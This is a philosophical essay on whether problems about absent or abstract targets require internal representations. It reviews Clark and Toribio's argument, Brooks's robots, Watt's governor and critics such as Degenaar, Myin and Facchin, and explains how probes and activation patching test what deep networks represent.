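# Representation-hungry problems and deep networks: do planning, look-ahead and multi-step inference show internal models at work?

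## Background: intelligence without representation, and how researchers look inside networks

An internal representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something and guides behaviour because it does so. Most cognitive science since the 1950s has used such states to explain intelligent behaviour. On this view, a commuter finds the way home because something in the commuter's head stands for the streets. From the 1980s on, a number of roboticists, psychologists and philosophers rejected such explanations, either for some of cognition or for nearly all of it. The hardest cases for them seem to be tasks that involve things the senses cannot reach, such as a chess move that nobody has played yet, as the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994. Artificial neural networks now perform many such tasks, and researchers can read and change every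 number inside a network, whereas no one has such complete access to a brain.

### Content and vehicle

A car's low-fuel light is a simple example of representation. A float in the tank falls with the petrol, and its position sets the voltage on a wire to a dashboard lamp, which lights when the voltage drops far enough. The voltage is the vehicle, the physical state that carries the representation. The content is what the voltage represents, in this case that the tank is nearly empty. Another car might carry the same content in a digital code, so one content can have different vehicles. The content can also be false. If the float sticks at the bottom, the voltage will represent the tank as nearly empty even when it is full.

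Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) argues that representation requires a user as well as the thing represented and the state that carries information about it. The user is a further process that acts on the state in place of the thing. In the car, the lamp circuit is the user. If the wire is cut, the voltage at the float still follows the petrol level, and a mechanic could still read that level with a voltmeter, but nothing in the car depends on the voltage any more. Philosophers disagree about what else a state needs before it counts as a representation.

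### Who rejects representation, and how much of it

Anti-representationalism is the view that cognition, or most of it, is best explained without internal representations. It comes in four main kinds. Behaviour-based robotics builds machines from many simple links between sensing and acting, with no central model of their surroundings. Dynamical systems theory describes brain, body and environment as quantities that change together under mathematical laws, whereas older theories described cognition as a sequence of operations on symbols. James Gibson's ecological psychology holds that the light reaching a moving animal carries enough information to steer by, so the animal doesn't need to rebuild the scene inside its head. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's radical enactivism holds that basic minds have no content, and that only creatures that share language or other public symbols do.

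Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, separates two claims that critics of representation make. The weaker is that psychology can often do without inner representations, and the stronger is that assigning content to parts of a brain is a confusion from the start. Anthony Chemero mostly supports the weaker claim by example, since he doubts that a priori arguments persuade anyone. Hutto and Myin defend the stronger one. They argue that nobody has explained, in terms a natural scientist could accept, how a state that merely varies with something in the world comes to be true or false of it. They grant that a person who speaks a language has thoughts with content, but deny that parts of the person's brain have content. A state inside an artificial network is also an inner part, so if the stronger claim is right, it rules out reading that state as a representation before anyone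 runs an experiment.

### Robots that use the world as their own model

The classical approach to controlling a mobile robot had three stages: build a model of the room from sensor data, plan a route through the model, and carry out the plan. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dropped the model. His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes robots made up of independent activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection to the world through sensing and movement.

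Brooks stacked these activities in layers. In one early robot, the bottom layer took readings from a ring of sonar sensors and steered away from anything too close. A second layer chose a new random heading every few seconds, so that the robot wandered. A third picked out a distant open space and headed for it, overriding the wandering as it did so. The bottom layer kept running throughout. If someone pushed a chair into the robot's path, a planner with a stored map would have to detect the change, correct the map and plan again. Brooks's robot would take its next sonar reading and turn, which is what he meant by using the world as its own model. The robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

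Brooks's claim was narrower than his paper's title suggests. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes a later passage in which Brooks said it was a misreading to think that the robots could contain no representation at all. He had rejected explicit goals inside the machine and the objective, one-to-one world models of traditional artificial intelligence, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

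### Watt's governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor holds a steam engine at a steady speed. It became the emblem of the dynamical approach in 1995, when the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared it with an imaginary "computational governor" that would do the same job by measuring and calculating. The imaginary device runs through a cycle:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
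3. If they match, return to step 1. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, then calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and return to step 1.

Watt's machine has no such steps. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then narrows the steam valve, less steam reaches the engine, and the engine slows. When a heavy load drags the speed down, the arms fall, the valve opens and the speed recovers. Van Gelder's preferred description is an equation for the angle of the arms, θ:

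d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n a gearing constant, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The three terms are the outward push from the rotation, the pull of gravity and the friction that keeps the arms from swinging for ever. In a second equation, the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on θ. The speed and the angle change smoothly and at the same time, and neither equation describes anything like a symbol.

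Van Gelder gave four reasons for thinking that the arm angle does not represent the speed. First, engineers explain the governor without mentioning representation. Second, a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one stand for the other. Third, the correlation fails anyway, because the arms lag behind the engine. Fourth, angle and speed continuously determine each other, which is a subtler relation than "standing for" can express.

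Bechtel rejected all four. The speed of a flywheel cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put that speed into a form the valve linkage could use. Because the linkage uses the angle of the arms, the angle does more than correlate with speed, whatever words engineers prefer. During the lag, the arms are briefly wrong about the speed, but representations can be wrong. When the arms hold still, van Gelder's own equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so every steady speed above a minimum has its own angle, and the mismatch lasts only while the speed is changing. Mutual influence does not rule out representation either, since a state can stand in for a thing and also help to change it.

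Bechtel seems to have the better case on the narrow question, but his standard for representation is easy to meet. If the angle of a metal arm is a representation, so are states of a great many feedback devices. Bechtel also allowed that van Gelder may have been arguing against richer representations, of the kind people use in reasoning. Clark and Toribio objected instead that the robots and the governor never lose contact with what they respond to.

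### What a deep network is

A deep network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as a board position or a sentence, enters as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored quantities called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The numbers each layer produces are called its activations, and they change from one input to the next even though the weights stay the same.

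Training sets the weights. It typically starts from random values, runs the network on a very large number of examples and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the output a little better. The designers choose the examples and the measure of success, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. In a classical chess program, the programmer decides which variable stands for the position of a piece. Nobody makes that decision for a trained network, so researchers have to find out by experiment what, if anything, an activation stands for.

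A game-playing network usually computes a policy, which maps each situation to a move or to a probability for each possible move. A winning move alone does not show how the network chose it. The network may have computed the move's consequences, or training may have linked similar-looking positions to that move.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. To write a sentence, it adds that token to the text, runs again on the longer text, and repeats. Any preparation for a later word must therefore be in the activations, since the word is not yet in the text. Most language models are transformers, which keep a separate list of activations for each token position. Components called attention heads carry information between positions, and other components transform the information within a position. For this reason, experimenters usually report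 the layer and position where they found something.

### Probe, ablation and activation patching

The experiments on these networks rely mainly on three tools. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Ablation removes part of a network, or sets its activations to zero, to show what depends on it. Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded during a run on a different input, to test whether the output changes accordingly.

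Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a twelve-layer transformer to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles on a grid, which it learned to do without error. The network processes each patch of the image at its own position, much as a language model does with each token, and an extra summary position supplies the answer. It outputs 2 for an image with a square and a rectangle, and 1 for a copy without the rectangle.

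Huang and Chang first ran the two-shape image and replaced the activations at the rectangle's position with those of the empty patches in the one-shape image. This is close to an ablation, since it deletes the rectangle from the calculation, and it changed the answer from 2 to 1. The opposite patch, which put the rectangle's activations into the one-shape run, changed the answer from 1 to 2. Both patches had these effects only in the early layers.

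Copying the square's activations from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2 when it was done in the middle layers. This is a stranger result, because the square is the same in both images and copying its activations should make no difference. By that depth, the activations at the square's position evidently also carry some information about the rest of the image.

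Huang and Chang then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read the total count from the activations at a single shape's position, and tested it on images outside the training set. The probe did badly in the early layers and was still imprecise in the middle layers, where the patches had flipped the answer. In the final layers it was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but patching those same activations there did not change the answer. The total was easy to read at that position, but the network's answer no longer depended on it. Similarly, a probe could read the count at the summary position by the middle layers, but patching that position affected the answer only in the final ones.

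A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The researcher trains the probe separately from the network, using the right answers. If the probe succeeds, the activations differ in some regular way when the count differs, but later layers may not respond to that difference. Similarly, the mechanic's voltmeter still works on a car whose lamp wire has snapped. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this limit as well established.

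A transformer can easily contain information it doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of language models, that if one position draws heavily on an earlier word, it will hold traces of that word even when no later computation uses them. They also warn that a flexible enough probe can score well by memorising the answers, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the network.

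One remedy is to combine the probe with an ablation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues, who erased the information a probe had identified from the activations and measured how the network's behaviour changed. They found that a high probe score did not reliably indicate that the information mattered to the task.

Interventions can mislead as well. Networks often hold the same information in several places, so ablating a part that normally contributes to the output may have no visible effect. Barez and colleagues add that an altered activation can produce the expected change through a different pathway from the one the experimenter had in mind. In the counting network, Huang and Chang took the rectangle's middle-layer activations from an image of three shapes and patched them into a run on the rectangle alone. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never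 reached 3, so those activations affect the count without carrying an accurate one. Huang and Chang want experimenters to probe and patch the same activations, because a patch alone cannot show whether a state influences the answer by carrying the count or by passing along some intermediate signal.

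## The argument that some problems need representation

Brooks's robots and Watt's governor never have to deal with anything that isn't acting on them at that moment. The chair reflects the sonar pulse, and the flywheel turns the spindle. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, built their reply to the anti-representationalists on this fact. They did not look for hidden representations inside the robots. They accepted such machines as cases of "complex but representation-free behavior" and asked what follows for the rest of cognition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

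1. A robot that avoids chairs, or a governor that steadies an engine, can do without internal representation because its surroundings supply a signal that drives its behaviour directly.
2. Every case study that the anti-representationalists had offered was of this kind.
3. People and other animals also succeed at problems for which their surroundings supply no such signal.
4. An agent that succeeds at such a problem must get the information from somewhere, and the obvious candidate is a state inside the agent that stands in for whatever sends no usable signal.
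5. The robots and the governor therefore do not show that cognition in general can do without representation.

The conclusion would hold even if the premise about stand-ins were false, because case studies that leave out the hard problems cannot show how anyone solves them. That premise, the one later critics attack, supports the further claim that minds probably do use representations for such problems.

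### What counts as a stand-in

Clark and Toribio took their account of representation from the philosopher John Haugeland's essay *Representational Genera* (1991). Haugeland set three conditions for a system that represents:

- It coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present to it.
- It does so by having something else stand in for that thing and guide behaviour in its place.
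- The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, in which other states can stand in for other things in a systematic way.

Haugeland's example of a system that doesn't represent is a plant that turns its leaves to follow the sun. The sun guides the leaves directly, so nothing in the plant has to stand in for it. But when a system has to deal with something that is only sometimes present, a substitute can have "the power to guide behavior" while that thing is absent. An online discussion, *representing plants* (2017), reproduces the passage.

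Gastric juices are a harder case. The stomach begins to secrete them before food arrives, so they prepare the body for a meal that is not there yet and might seem to stand in for it. Clark and Toribio exclude them because the juices are not part of a wider representational scheme. Moving a pin an inch on a street map makes it mark a different place, by the same rule that fixed the first one. The stomach cannot vary its juices in a comparable way to make them stand in for a range of other things. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, objects that mentioning a "representational scheme" in a definition of representation makes the definition circular. One could probably avoid this by describing the scheme as a set of states that vary systematically with what they stand in for.

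The governor's arms represent nothing under Haugeland's conditions, because the engine's speed is always there to move them. Bechtel counted the angle of the arms as a representation because the valve linkage uses it. The two standards differ on whether a state can represent something that is still present. Clark and Toribio's reply doesn't depend on which is right, since the governor never has to work while disconnected from its flywheel.

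### Absent and abstract targets

Clark and Toribio call a problem representation-hungry if it either involves "reasoning about absent, non-existent, or counterfactual states of affairs" or requires an agent to be "selectively sensitive to parameters whose ambient physical manifestations are complex and ...".

"Reasoning" has a broad sense here. Degenaar and Myin (2014) point out in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* that it includes keeping track of something and anticipating something not yet present. A friend in another city is absent, a bridge nobody has built is non-existent, and what would have happened if engineers had chosen another site for a bridge is counterfactual. A chess player who considers giving up a queen is also thinking about counterfactual positions, most of which will never appear on the board.

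Facchin defines the terms more exactly: a target is absent if it sends no signal that the agent can rely on. By that test, the number 3 is absent for someone solving x² = 9, although most people would call it abstract. Clark and Toribio reserve "abstract" for things whose signals are too varied or too tangled for the agent to use directly. Thinking about an absent target also need not be detached from action. A shopper choosing beans for tomorrow's coffee is walking past shelves and handling packets, but the coffee that guides the choice does not exist yet.

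Clark and Toribio's main example of the absent comes from macaques. In fights between these monkeys, support from a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and monkeys who groom her tend to get that support. So macaques often avoid fighting rivals they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming has stopped. Neither the grooming nor the fight in which the female would help is present at that point, so watching the grooming must have caused a lasting change in the observer. Clark and Toribio conclude that a good explanation will "prima facie need to acknowledge some kind of representations" of the social hierarchy, together with stored knowledge of past grooming.

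The example is better evidence of a lasting inner change than of a representation of the hierarchy, because a macaque that had simply become wary of one rival would avoid the same fights. The evidence for a representation would be stronger if, when the female lost her rank, the macaque at once stopped avoiding the monkeys that groomed her. Wariness alone could not explain that change, since the macaque would have to lose its wariness of each monkey separately.

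Clark and Toribio illustrate the abstract condition with the task of picking out all and only the Pope's belongings. These include a ring, robes, a mitre and a staff, which look nothing alike. A detector of red things can rely on wavelength, but no law of nature ties ownership to a particular pattern of light. In *Being There* (1997), which Degenaar and Myin quote, Clark argued that the system must first bring such different inputs to "a common inner state or process". Later processing can then work on that state, whose content is the abstract property.

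The words "all and only" make the task harder still. A perfect copy of the Pope's ring in a souvenir shop reflects the same light as the original, but it belongs to the shop. Only a history of gifts and purchases distinguishes the two, and that history is absent in Clark and Toribio's sense. Their example of an abstract target therefore also involves absent ones.

### Compressing and dilating an input space

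Clark and Toribio also describe the demand geometrically. Each sensory input is a point in a space, and inputs that are alike on the surface lie close together. A system that responds to an abstract property has to reshape this space. It compresses the space when it brings distant points together, so that it treats the ring and the robe alike, and dilates the space when it pushes neighbouring points apart, so that it treats two objects that look almost the same differently.

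A greenhouse alarm, invented here for the purpose, shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the plants are in danger below 5°C and above 35°C. Danger then has two opposite physical signs, cold and heat, and no single threshold on the thermometer picks it out. From the temperature x, the alarm computes

h(x) = 10 × max(0, |x − 20| − 15)

and sounds whenever h is above zero. At 0°C and at 40°C, h is 50, so two readings that were forty degrees apart have become the same number. At 34°C, h is 0, and at 36°C it is 10, so two readings that were two degrees apart are now ten units apart. The bell doesn't need the temperature any more, only h.

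A trained network can do the same with far more numbers. Its hidden layers, between the input and the output, can produce similar activations for photographs of a dog from the front and from behind, although the two images have little in common as patterns of light. They can also distinguish the dog from a wolf in the same pose.

### How strong the conclusion is

Clark and Toribio claimed less than their readers often suppose. Their claim was "prima facie", meaning that it holds on first appearance, until something better turns up. They did not say it was "simply inconceivable" for counterfactual reasoning or selective response to abstract features to succumb to "some unexpected, representation-free, kind of explanation". They objected that nobody had yet produced such an explanation, and that the robots and the governor did not amount to one.

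Degenaar and Myin report that many people came to think the argument revealed a "principled barrier" to explanations without representation. They quote the philosophers Robert Wilson and Lucia Foglia, who wrote in 2011 that a theory of intelligent behaviour with no representations at all "faces insuperable difficulties". Degenaar and Myin themselves examine the thesis that cognition about the absent or the abstract *necessitates* representations. Facchin replies that this is the wrong target, because Clark and Toribio offered an empirical challenge, which a successful explanation without representations would meet. Clark and Toribio's own wording supports Facchin's reading.

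Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, also reads the argument as a challenge, and takes a phenomenon to call for representation if representations can explain it and it is very hard to see how anything else could. This is an inference to the only plausible explanation available, so each serious rival weakens it. It is also an inference from the nature of a problem to the mechanism that solves it, made without examining the mechanism. In 1994 that was hard to avoid for monkeys and people, but researchers can examine the mechanism inside a trained network.

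Schlosser adds planning to the list of representation-hungry phenomena. A person deliberates here and now, but a plan has to last until the person carries it out. Suppose someone decides to spend part of April in a place with beautiful beaches, then later chooses the place, books a flight and gets up early to catch it. The surroundings are different at every stage, so something in the person must preserve the plan from one stage to the next. That something must also guide further planning, because the original decision left most of the details open.

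An opponent could answer that a decision merely creates a disposition to act when the occasion arises. Schlosser grants that this may be true in simple cases, such as deciding to invite a friend to dinner on next seeing her at work. But the April plan specifies no particular act, so the decision creates no particular disposition. Habit can't explain the plan either, since this may be the person's first such holiday. Schlosser argues that none of the other resources anti-representationalists have offered, including dynamical systems theory and the re-enactment of past perceptions, explains plans of this kind. He allows that this does not prove a non-representational explanation impossible.

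In a game-playing network, the counterpart of a habit is a cached response, a learned link from situation to action that gives the right output without computing the consequences. To distinguish a cached response from an internal state that represents future moves, researchers have to look inside the network or change the situation.

### Degrees of representation

Clark and Toribio proposed "a rich continuum of degrees and types of representationality" rather than a simple yes or no on whether a system represents. In systems near one end, like the sun-tracking plant, a physical signal drives the response more or less directly. Systems further along compress and dilate their inputs, so that their inner states group things by a property that the raw signals do not share. Systems that build and rearrange explicit symbols, as in classical artificial intelligence, are much further along still.

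A modest notion of representation requires only the middle of this range, an inner state that groups varied inputs together and that later processing uses. A network's hidden feature detectors already meet this standard. For example, a pattern of activation that responds to dogs in many poses is a modest representation of dogs if later layers use it. This view is not unique to Clark and Toribio. Facchin, an opponent of representation, cites Clark and two other philosophers for the view that a network's representations are patterns of activity in its hidden layers.

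Even the modest notion of representation requires the network to use the information. The total that Huang and Chang's probe decoded from the final layers at a single shape's position would therefore not count as a representation, because the network's answer did not depend on it.

On the modest notion, then, deep networks contain representations, and a dog detector is enough to show it. The detector meets the abstract condition but not the absent one, because the dog is in its input. A strict reader of Haugeland could refuse to call its state a representation, for the same reason they would refuse to call the governor's arms one. A network that looks ahead would, unlike the detector, have a state that stands in for a move or word absent from its input and guides what the network does now. Requiring that state to belong to a systematic scheme is a further demand. Two people can agree on every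 measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it represents, if one requires more of a representation than the other.

### Who granted the point

Some critics of representation accept that higher cognition requires it, but fewer do than philosophers often suggest. Schlosser distinguishes modest anti-representationalists, who hold that a large part of cognition needs no representations, from radical ones, who seek to explain all cognition without them. The modest group includes the linguist George Lakoff and the philosophers Mark Johnson, Hubert Dreyfus and Shaun Gallagher. They typically restrict their claim to skilled coping, which is fluent, unreflective activity such as driving a familiar car or improvising jazz. According to Schlosser, they grant that higher cognition and deliberate planning require representation. The distinction between skilled coping and higher cognition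 is often described as one between "online" cognition, which deals with what is present, and "offline" cognition, which does not.

Dreyfus explained habitual skill by saying that past experience shapes the brain so that each new perception sets it moving towards a stable state, and the right movements follow. In his view, such states "could be called representations", but only in a "very weak sense". Schlosser writes that Dreyfus "seems to accept" that explaining planned action requires representational mental states. One of the works Schlosser cites for this view dates from 1991, before Clark and Toribio's argument appeared, so Dreyfus probably did not get it from them. Lakoff and Johnson also shared part of Clark and Toribio's picture before then, in a work from 1980.

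Schlosser puts Brooks, van Gelder, Chemero, Evan Thompson, and Hutto and Myin on the radical side. Brooks fits awkwardly there because he allowed that his robots might contain partial models of the world. Chemero did not concede that higher cognition needs representation and, as Degenaar and Myin note, pointed to a non-representational model of imagined action as a counterexample. Schlosser says that Chemero and Michael Silberstein "seem to admit, implicitly" that dynamical systems theory cannot explain planning, because they treat an intention as part of the action itself and so leave no room for one formed in advance. But this is a consequence Schlosser draws from their theory, not one they granted themselves.

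Radical enactivists accept that some thought has content. In a blog post introducing their book *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin write that "some non-basic forms of cognition are content-involving", meaning that some cognitive acts state how things are, truly or falsely. They add that they are not "content deniers". They can accept, for example, that a person who judges that the last train has gone may be wrong. Clark and Toribio's claim, however, concerns states inside the person that carry content and explain the judgement. Radical enactivists reject that explanation, though they agree that contentful thinking needs explaining. Facchin describes them as comfortable with content so long as nobody treats it as something that physical items carry inside an agent.

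In *Do babies represent?*, Rolla (2022), who defends radical enactivism, writes of higher cognition that "plausibly some cognition is representational". Rolla explains this by appealing to public symbols, such as clay tokens, written words and numerals, which people learn to use by taking part in shared practices. Rolla allows that one might call these symbols representations, but says that they are not mental representations in the classic sense. The remark is therefore not a concession, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

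Even for language users, Degenaar and Myin do not concede that representations are needed, but they claim only that it "does not seem contradictory" to suppose that sophisticated thinking involves public symbols and no inner representations. People would learn the skill from symbols on paper or in speech and could later exercise it with no representation present, inside or outside the head. Schlosser considers this the weakest point in accounts that start from social practice. Once an ability no longer needs outside support, Schlosser argues, something in the agent has to sustain it, and the only candidates are representations and dispositions. If dispositions are too simple to explain an open-ended plan, representations must explain it.

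Clark and Toribio's macaques have no language, so even the appeal to public symbols cannot explain their behaviour. Hutto and Myin class the cognition of non-human animals as basic and therefore without content. They say that basic cognition can still be sensitive to information in "quite complex and temporally removed ways", so on their view a macaque can respond today to last week's grooming without representing it. Human infants raise the same difficulty. Rolla acknowledges that the radical enactivist account of how higher cognition arises would fail if experiments showed that children represent their surroundings before they learn to speak.

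## Objections to the argument

Clark and Toribio's critics agree that people can think about absent friends and unbuilt bridges, but they dispute the inference from that ability to an internal state that stands in for the friend or the bridge. Some argue that the inference is invalid, or that Clark and Toribio underestimate how much information the surroundings contain. Others take up the challenge of explaining the ability without such a state.

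### A sideboard that is no longer there

Degenaar and Myin imagine a woman who has to walk round a sideboard whenever she goes down her hallway. After some years someone takes the sideboard away. The lights are off, or her mind is elsewhere, and she walks the same curve as before. The argument they draw from the case has four steps:

1. While the sideboard stood there, the processes that produced the curve either represented it or merely responded to it.
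2. Taking the sideboard away changes the hallway and leaves those processes as they were.
3. If they did not represent the sideboard before, they do not start to represent it now.
4. The absence of a thing is therefore no reason, taken alone, to suppose that someone represents it.

One objection uses the example of a woman who walks round the place where a sideboard used to stand. It does not depend on whether she represented the sideboard when it was there. If ordinary seeing and walking involve representations, so does this detour, and if they don't, the sideboard's absence adds none. The question about absent things therefore becomes a question about basic cognition, on which the two sides already disagreed.

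A weakness of the example is that the woman, who steers round empty floor where the sideboard used to be, doesn't succeed at anything. Clark and Toribio asked how people and animals get things right when the thing that matters sends no signal. In a better case, which Degenaar and Myin touch on, the sideboard is still there but the lights are off. The woman then avoids an object she can't see, and habit is enough to explain how. So a cached response can cope with a target that sends no signal, provided the target hasn't moved.

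Suppose a woman is about to cross a familiar room in the dark when her flatmate calls out that the sideboard is now a metre further left. She gets round it at the first attempt. Habit can't explain this, because she has never walked that curve before. The flatmate's words changed some state in her that now guides her round the sideboard in its new place, and that will guide her wrongly if the flatmate misjudged the distance. Degenaar and Myin could call this state a response to the words, but it also meets Haugeland's requirements for a stand-in, at least as far as guiding behaviour goes. Degenaar and Myin's argument refutes the claim that behaviour directed at something absent must involve representation. It is much weaker against Clark and Toribio's claim that representation is the best explanation anyone has offered for successes like this one.

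### A piece of iron and a spark plug

Clark and Toribio's argument about abstract targets, such as the Pope's belongings, relies on very different inputs converging on a common inner state. Degenaar and Myin reply that convergence is common outside minds and does not create representation there. A hand can push a small piece of iron, a breath can blow it and a magnet can pull it. These causes have little in common physically, yet they converge on one effect, and nobody concludes that the iron's movement represents them. Claiming that convergence creates representation inside a head requires a separate theory of representation, and that theory, rather than the convergence, would then justify the claim.

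Critics also find an inconsistency in the argument. Clark and Toribio allow that a simple signal, such as an echo, can guide behaviour without representing anything. In the abstract case, the common inner state guides later processing in the same way, so it is unclear why that state should count as a representation when the signal does not.

The natural reply is that Bechtel's account of representation requires a user, and no further process uses the iron's movement as a stand-in for the hand or the magnet. Degenaar and Myin anticipate this in a footnote, where they say that the wider role of a cognitive process might make it representational, but that this would be a different argument from the one about abstract properties. That seems right, because whether a state represents anything depends on the rest of the system, even if convergence can suggest what it might represent.

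A car engine is a harder case because it has a user. The firing rate of the spark plugs depends on the positions of the pedals and the cruise control, and many different combinations produce the same rate. Facchin takes this example from the philosopher William Ramsey, who used it to show that systems without representations often respond to abstract targets. The engine acts on the firing rate, so anyone who accepts Bechtel's standard may have to count the rate as a modest representation of something like the speed the driver wants. A follower of Haugeland can reject this because the pedals are always present. But on that view, a state that responds to an abstract property of something present is not a representation, so the abstract condition supports Clark and Toribio only when the target is also absent. Degenaar and Myin have the better case on this half of the argument.

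### Describing a task and explaining it

Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* opens with Copernicus. In the old astronomy, the stars circled the Earth each night, and a solid sphere held them in formation. Copernicus explained the nightly motion by the Earth's rotation, so the stars could stand still and no longer needed a sphere to hold them in place, but he kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey suspects that representation has similarly survived as a theoretical posit after the reason for it was lost.

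According to Facchin, the book also contains an objection to the argument from representation-hunger. It has three premises:

1. Clark and Toribio pick out hungry problems with words such as "reasoning" and "thinking".
2. Those words already describe someone as representing things.
3. Whatever fits such a description involves representation by definition.

The argument then shows only that representational processes involve representations, which nobody had denied. The philosopher Farid Zahnoun makes a related charge, that people who make the argument confuse what needs explaining with what explains it. They may infer, for example, that because a person's thought is about a bridge, something inside the person must be about the bridge too. Zahnoun traces this inference to the old principle that like causes like.

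Facchin distinguishes states of a whole person from states of the person's parts. Beliefs and imaginings belong to the whole person, who can usually report them. Clark and Toribio's claim is about states of the parts, which nobody can find by introspection, so they cannot establish it by pointing out that people have beliefs about absent things.

Degenaar and Myin consider someone who stipulates that any capacity for dealing with absent or abstract things is representational, and that any inner state with a role in such a capacity is therefore representational too. They raise two objections. No discovery in neuroscience could then count as evidence for or against representation. The inner states also could not explain why the capacity is representational, because they would count as representational only through their role in it. Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, similarly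 warns against defining cognition as whatever involves representations, because the definition restricts theorising for no good reason and weakens the empirical standing of the claim that cognition involves representations.

These criticisms apply to careless versions of the argument but not to every version, because many of the tasks can be described without mentioning thought. For example, a macaque keeps its distance from a rival it saw grooming a powerful female last week. This describes a movement and a past event, and leaves open what goes on inside the macaque. Facchin, who has no wish to help representationalists, makes the same point against Ramsey. Haugeland's definition also doesn't count every inner state involved in such a task as a representation. A particular state has to stand in for the absent thing and guide behaviour in its place. Changing that state should then change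 behaviour as if the absent thing had been different, and an experiment could show that it doesn't. The warning about words still matters, and it applies equally to a machine that people describe as planning.

### What the surroundings supply

Facchin's own objection is that the challenge rests on a presupposition about the world outside the agent. The fact that a cathedral sends no signal to an airport does not mean that the airport contains no information about the cathedral. To move from one to the other, one has to assume that environments are in general "informationally hostile to cognizers", so that when the target itself supplies no usable information, nothing else in the environment supplies it either. Facchin calls this the informational unavailability presupposition. The objection runs:

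1. Success with an absent or abstract target suggests an inner representation only if the agent could not have got the information from the surroundings.
2. In general, the agent can get it from the surroundings.
3. Success with such targets is therefore not, in general, a sign of inner representation.

Facchin's main example is a traveller called Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan's cathedral, some 60 kilometres away. This is her first visit, so she can have no mental map of the city. She takes a train from the airport to Milan Central, then the yellow metro line to the Duomo stop, where the cathedral is in front of her. On the way she can rely on signs, a metro map, her phone or the people at an information desk.

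Other examples suggest that Benedetta is not unusual. Experienced bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, so the row preserves the order. Sudoku players write the possible values into each cell. Some wasps leave a chemical on places they have already searched, so they don't have to remember them. Facchin also cites robots without memory that learn to solve mazes, and a small network that distinguishes mines from rocks by sonar.

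An obvious answer is that Benedetta has to understand the signs and choose between them. The airport has signs to the toilets, the car park and the trains, and an arrow beside the word "trains" guides only someone who can read it and wants a train. Facchin replies that this answer is either false or irrelevant. It is false if it means that signs do not make information available, since that is what signs are for. It is irrelevant if it is a request for an account of how Benedetta interprets and selects signs, because he never promised one. He claims only that her success is no reason to posit representations, not that she has none.

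One objection is that selection can happen without representation, as when a female cricket finds a mate by his song. Her body lets that song through and shuts out other sounds, so she never has to decide what to listen to. But a cricket's anatomy always selects the same thing. Benedetta, a traveller following signs from a station platform, could come back next week for a football match and follow different signs from the same platform. Her eyes and the signs would be the same, so the difference must come from a change in her that concerns a stadium she cannot yet see.

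Facchin's reply also addresses whether information is available, whereas Clark and Toribio described cases where the information in the surroundings is "insufficient to guide behavior". Available information can still be insufficient in that sense. The airport contains enough information to get a traveller to the cathedral, the stadium or the lake, so it does not determine where any particular traveller goes. Facchin could answer that if a representation selects the sign, something else must select the representation, which starts a regress. But the regress need not start, because a goal might steer Benedetta's attention directly, just as a lamp circuit responds to a voltage without another state determining whether it does so.

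The words "in general" cause a further difficulty. Facchin's examples usefully show that the surroundings often carry more information than philosophers assume. But Clark and Toribio were challenging thinkers who deny inner representations in all cognition, and some cases that a universal claim fails to cover are enough to challenge it. A blindfold chess player, for example, hears each move once and has no board to look at. Facchin mentions dreams and unprompted memories as cases of this type but sets them aside as exceptional. They may be rare, but a theory of all cognition has to explain them too.

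Facchin's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Both sides agree that behaviour depends on states inside the agent, but the representationalist also claims that those states represent. Students of animal behaviour generally want evidence for that claim before they accept it, following Morgan's canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one explains what it does. Facchin applies the rule to Clark and Toribio's macaques. Monkeys that groom each other also tend to forage and sleep close together, and dominant monkeys give displays so clear that even untrained people can read them. A macaque may have learned to associate one monkey with the powerful female it often sees nearby. A representationalist can still ask how a learned association differs from a very simple stand-in.

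### If seeing and moving are hungry too

Facchin has a second argument, which grants the presupposition and tries to show that representationalists have already lost by their own standards:

1. Representationalists hold that the things people see are abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense, because the image on the retina does not determine what caused it.
2. They also hold that a moving body is absent in the same sense, because signals from the limbs reach the brain too late to steer a fast movement.
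3. Ordinary seeing and moving are therefore representation-hungry by their own lights.
4. Clark and Toribio concede that simple robots sense and move without representations.
5. Representationalists must therefore concede that their opponents have already explained representation-hungry behaviour.

The size of a sphere's image on the retina depends on the ratio of its radius to its distance. A ball of radius r at distance d therefore casts the same image as a ball of radius 2r at distance 2d, and as infinitely many others. Many psychologists posit inner representations that go beyond the image to explain how people can still see a ball's size. They also explain fast and accurate movement by an inner prediction of where the limb is, because sensory signals from the limb arrive late.

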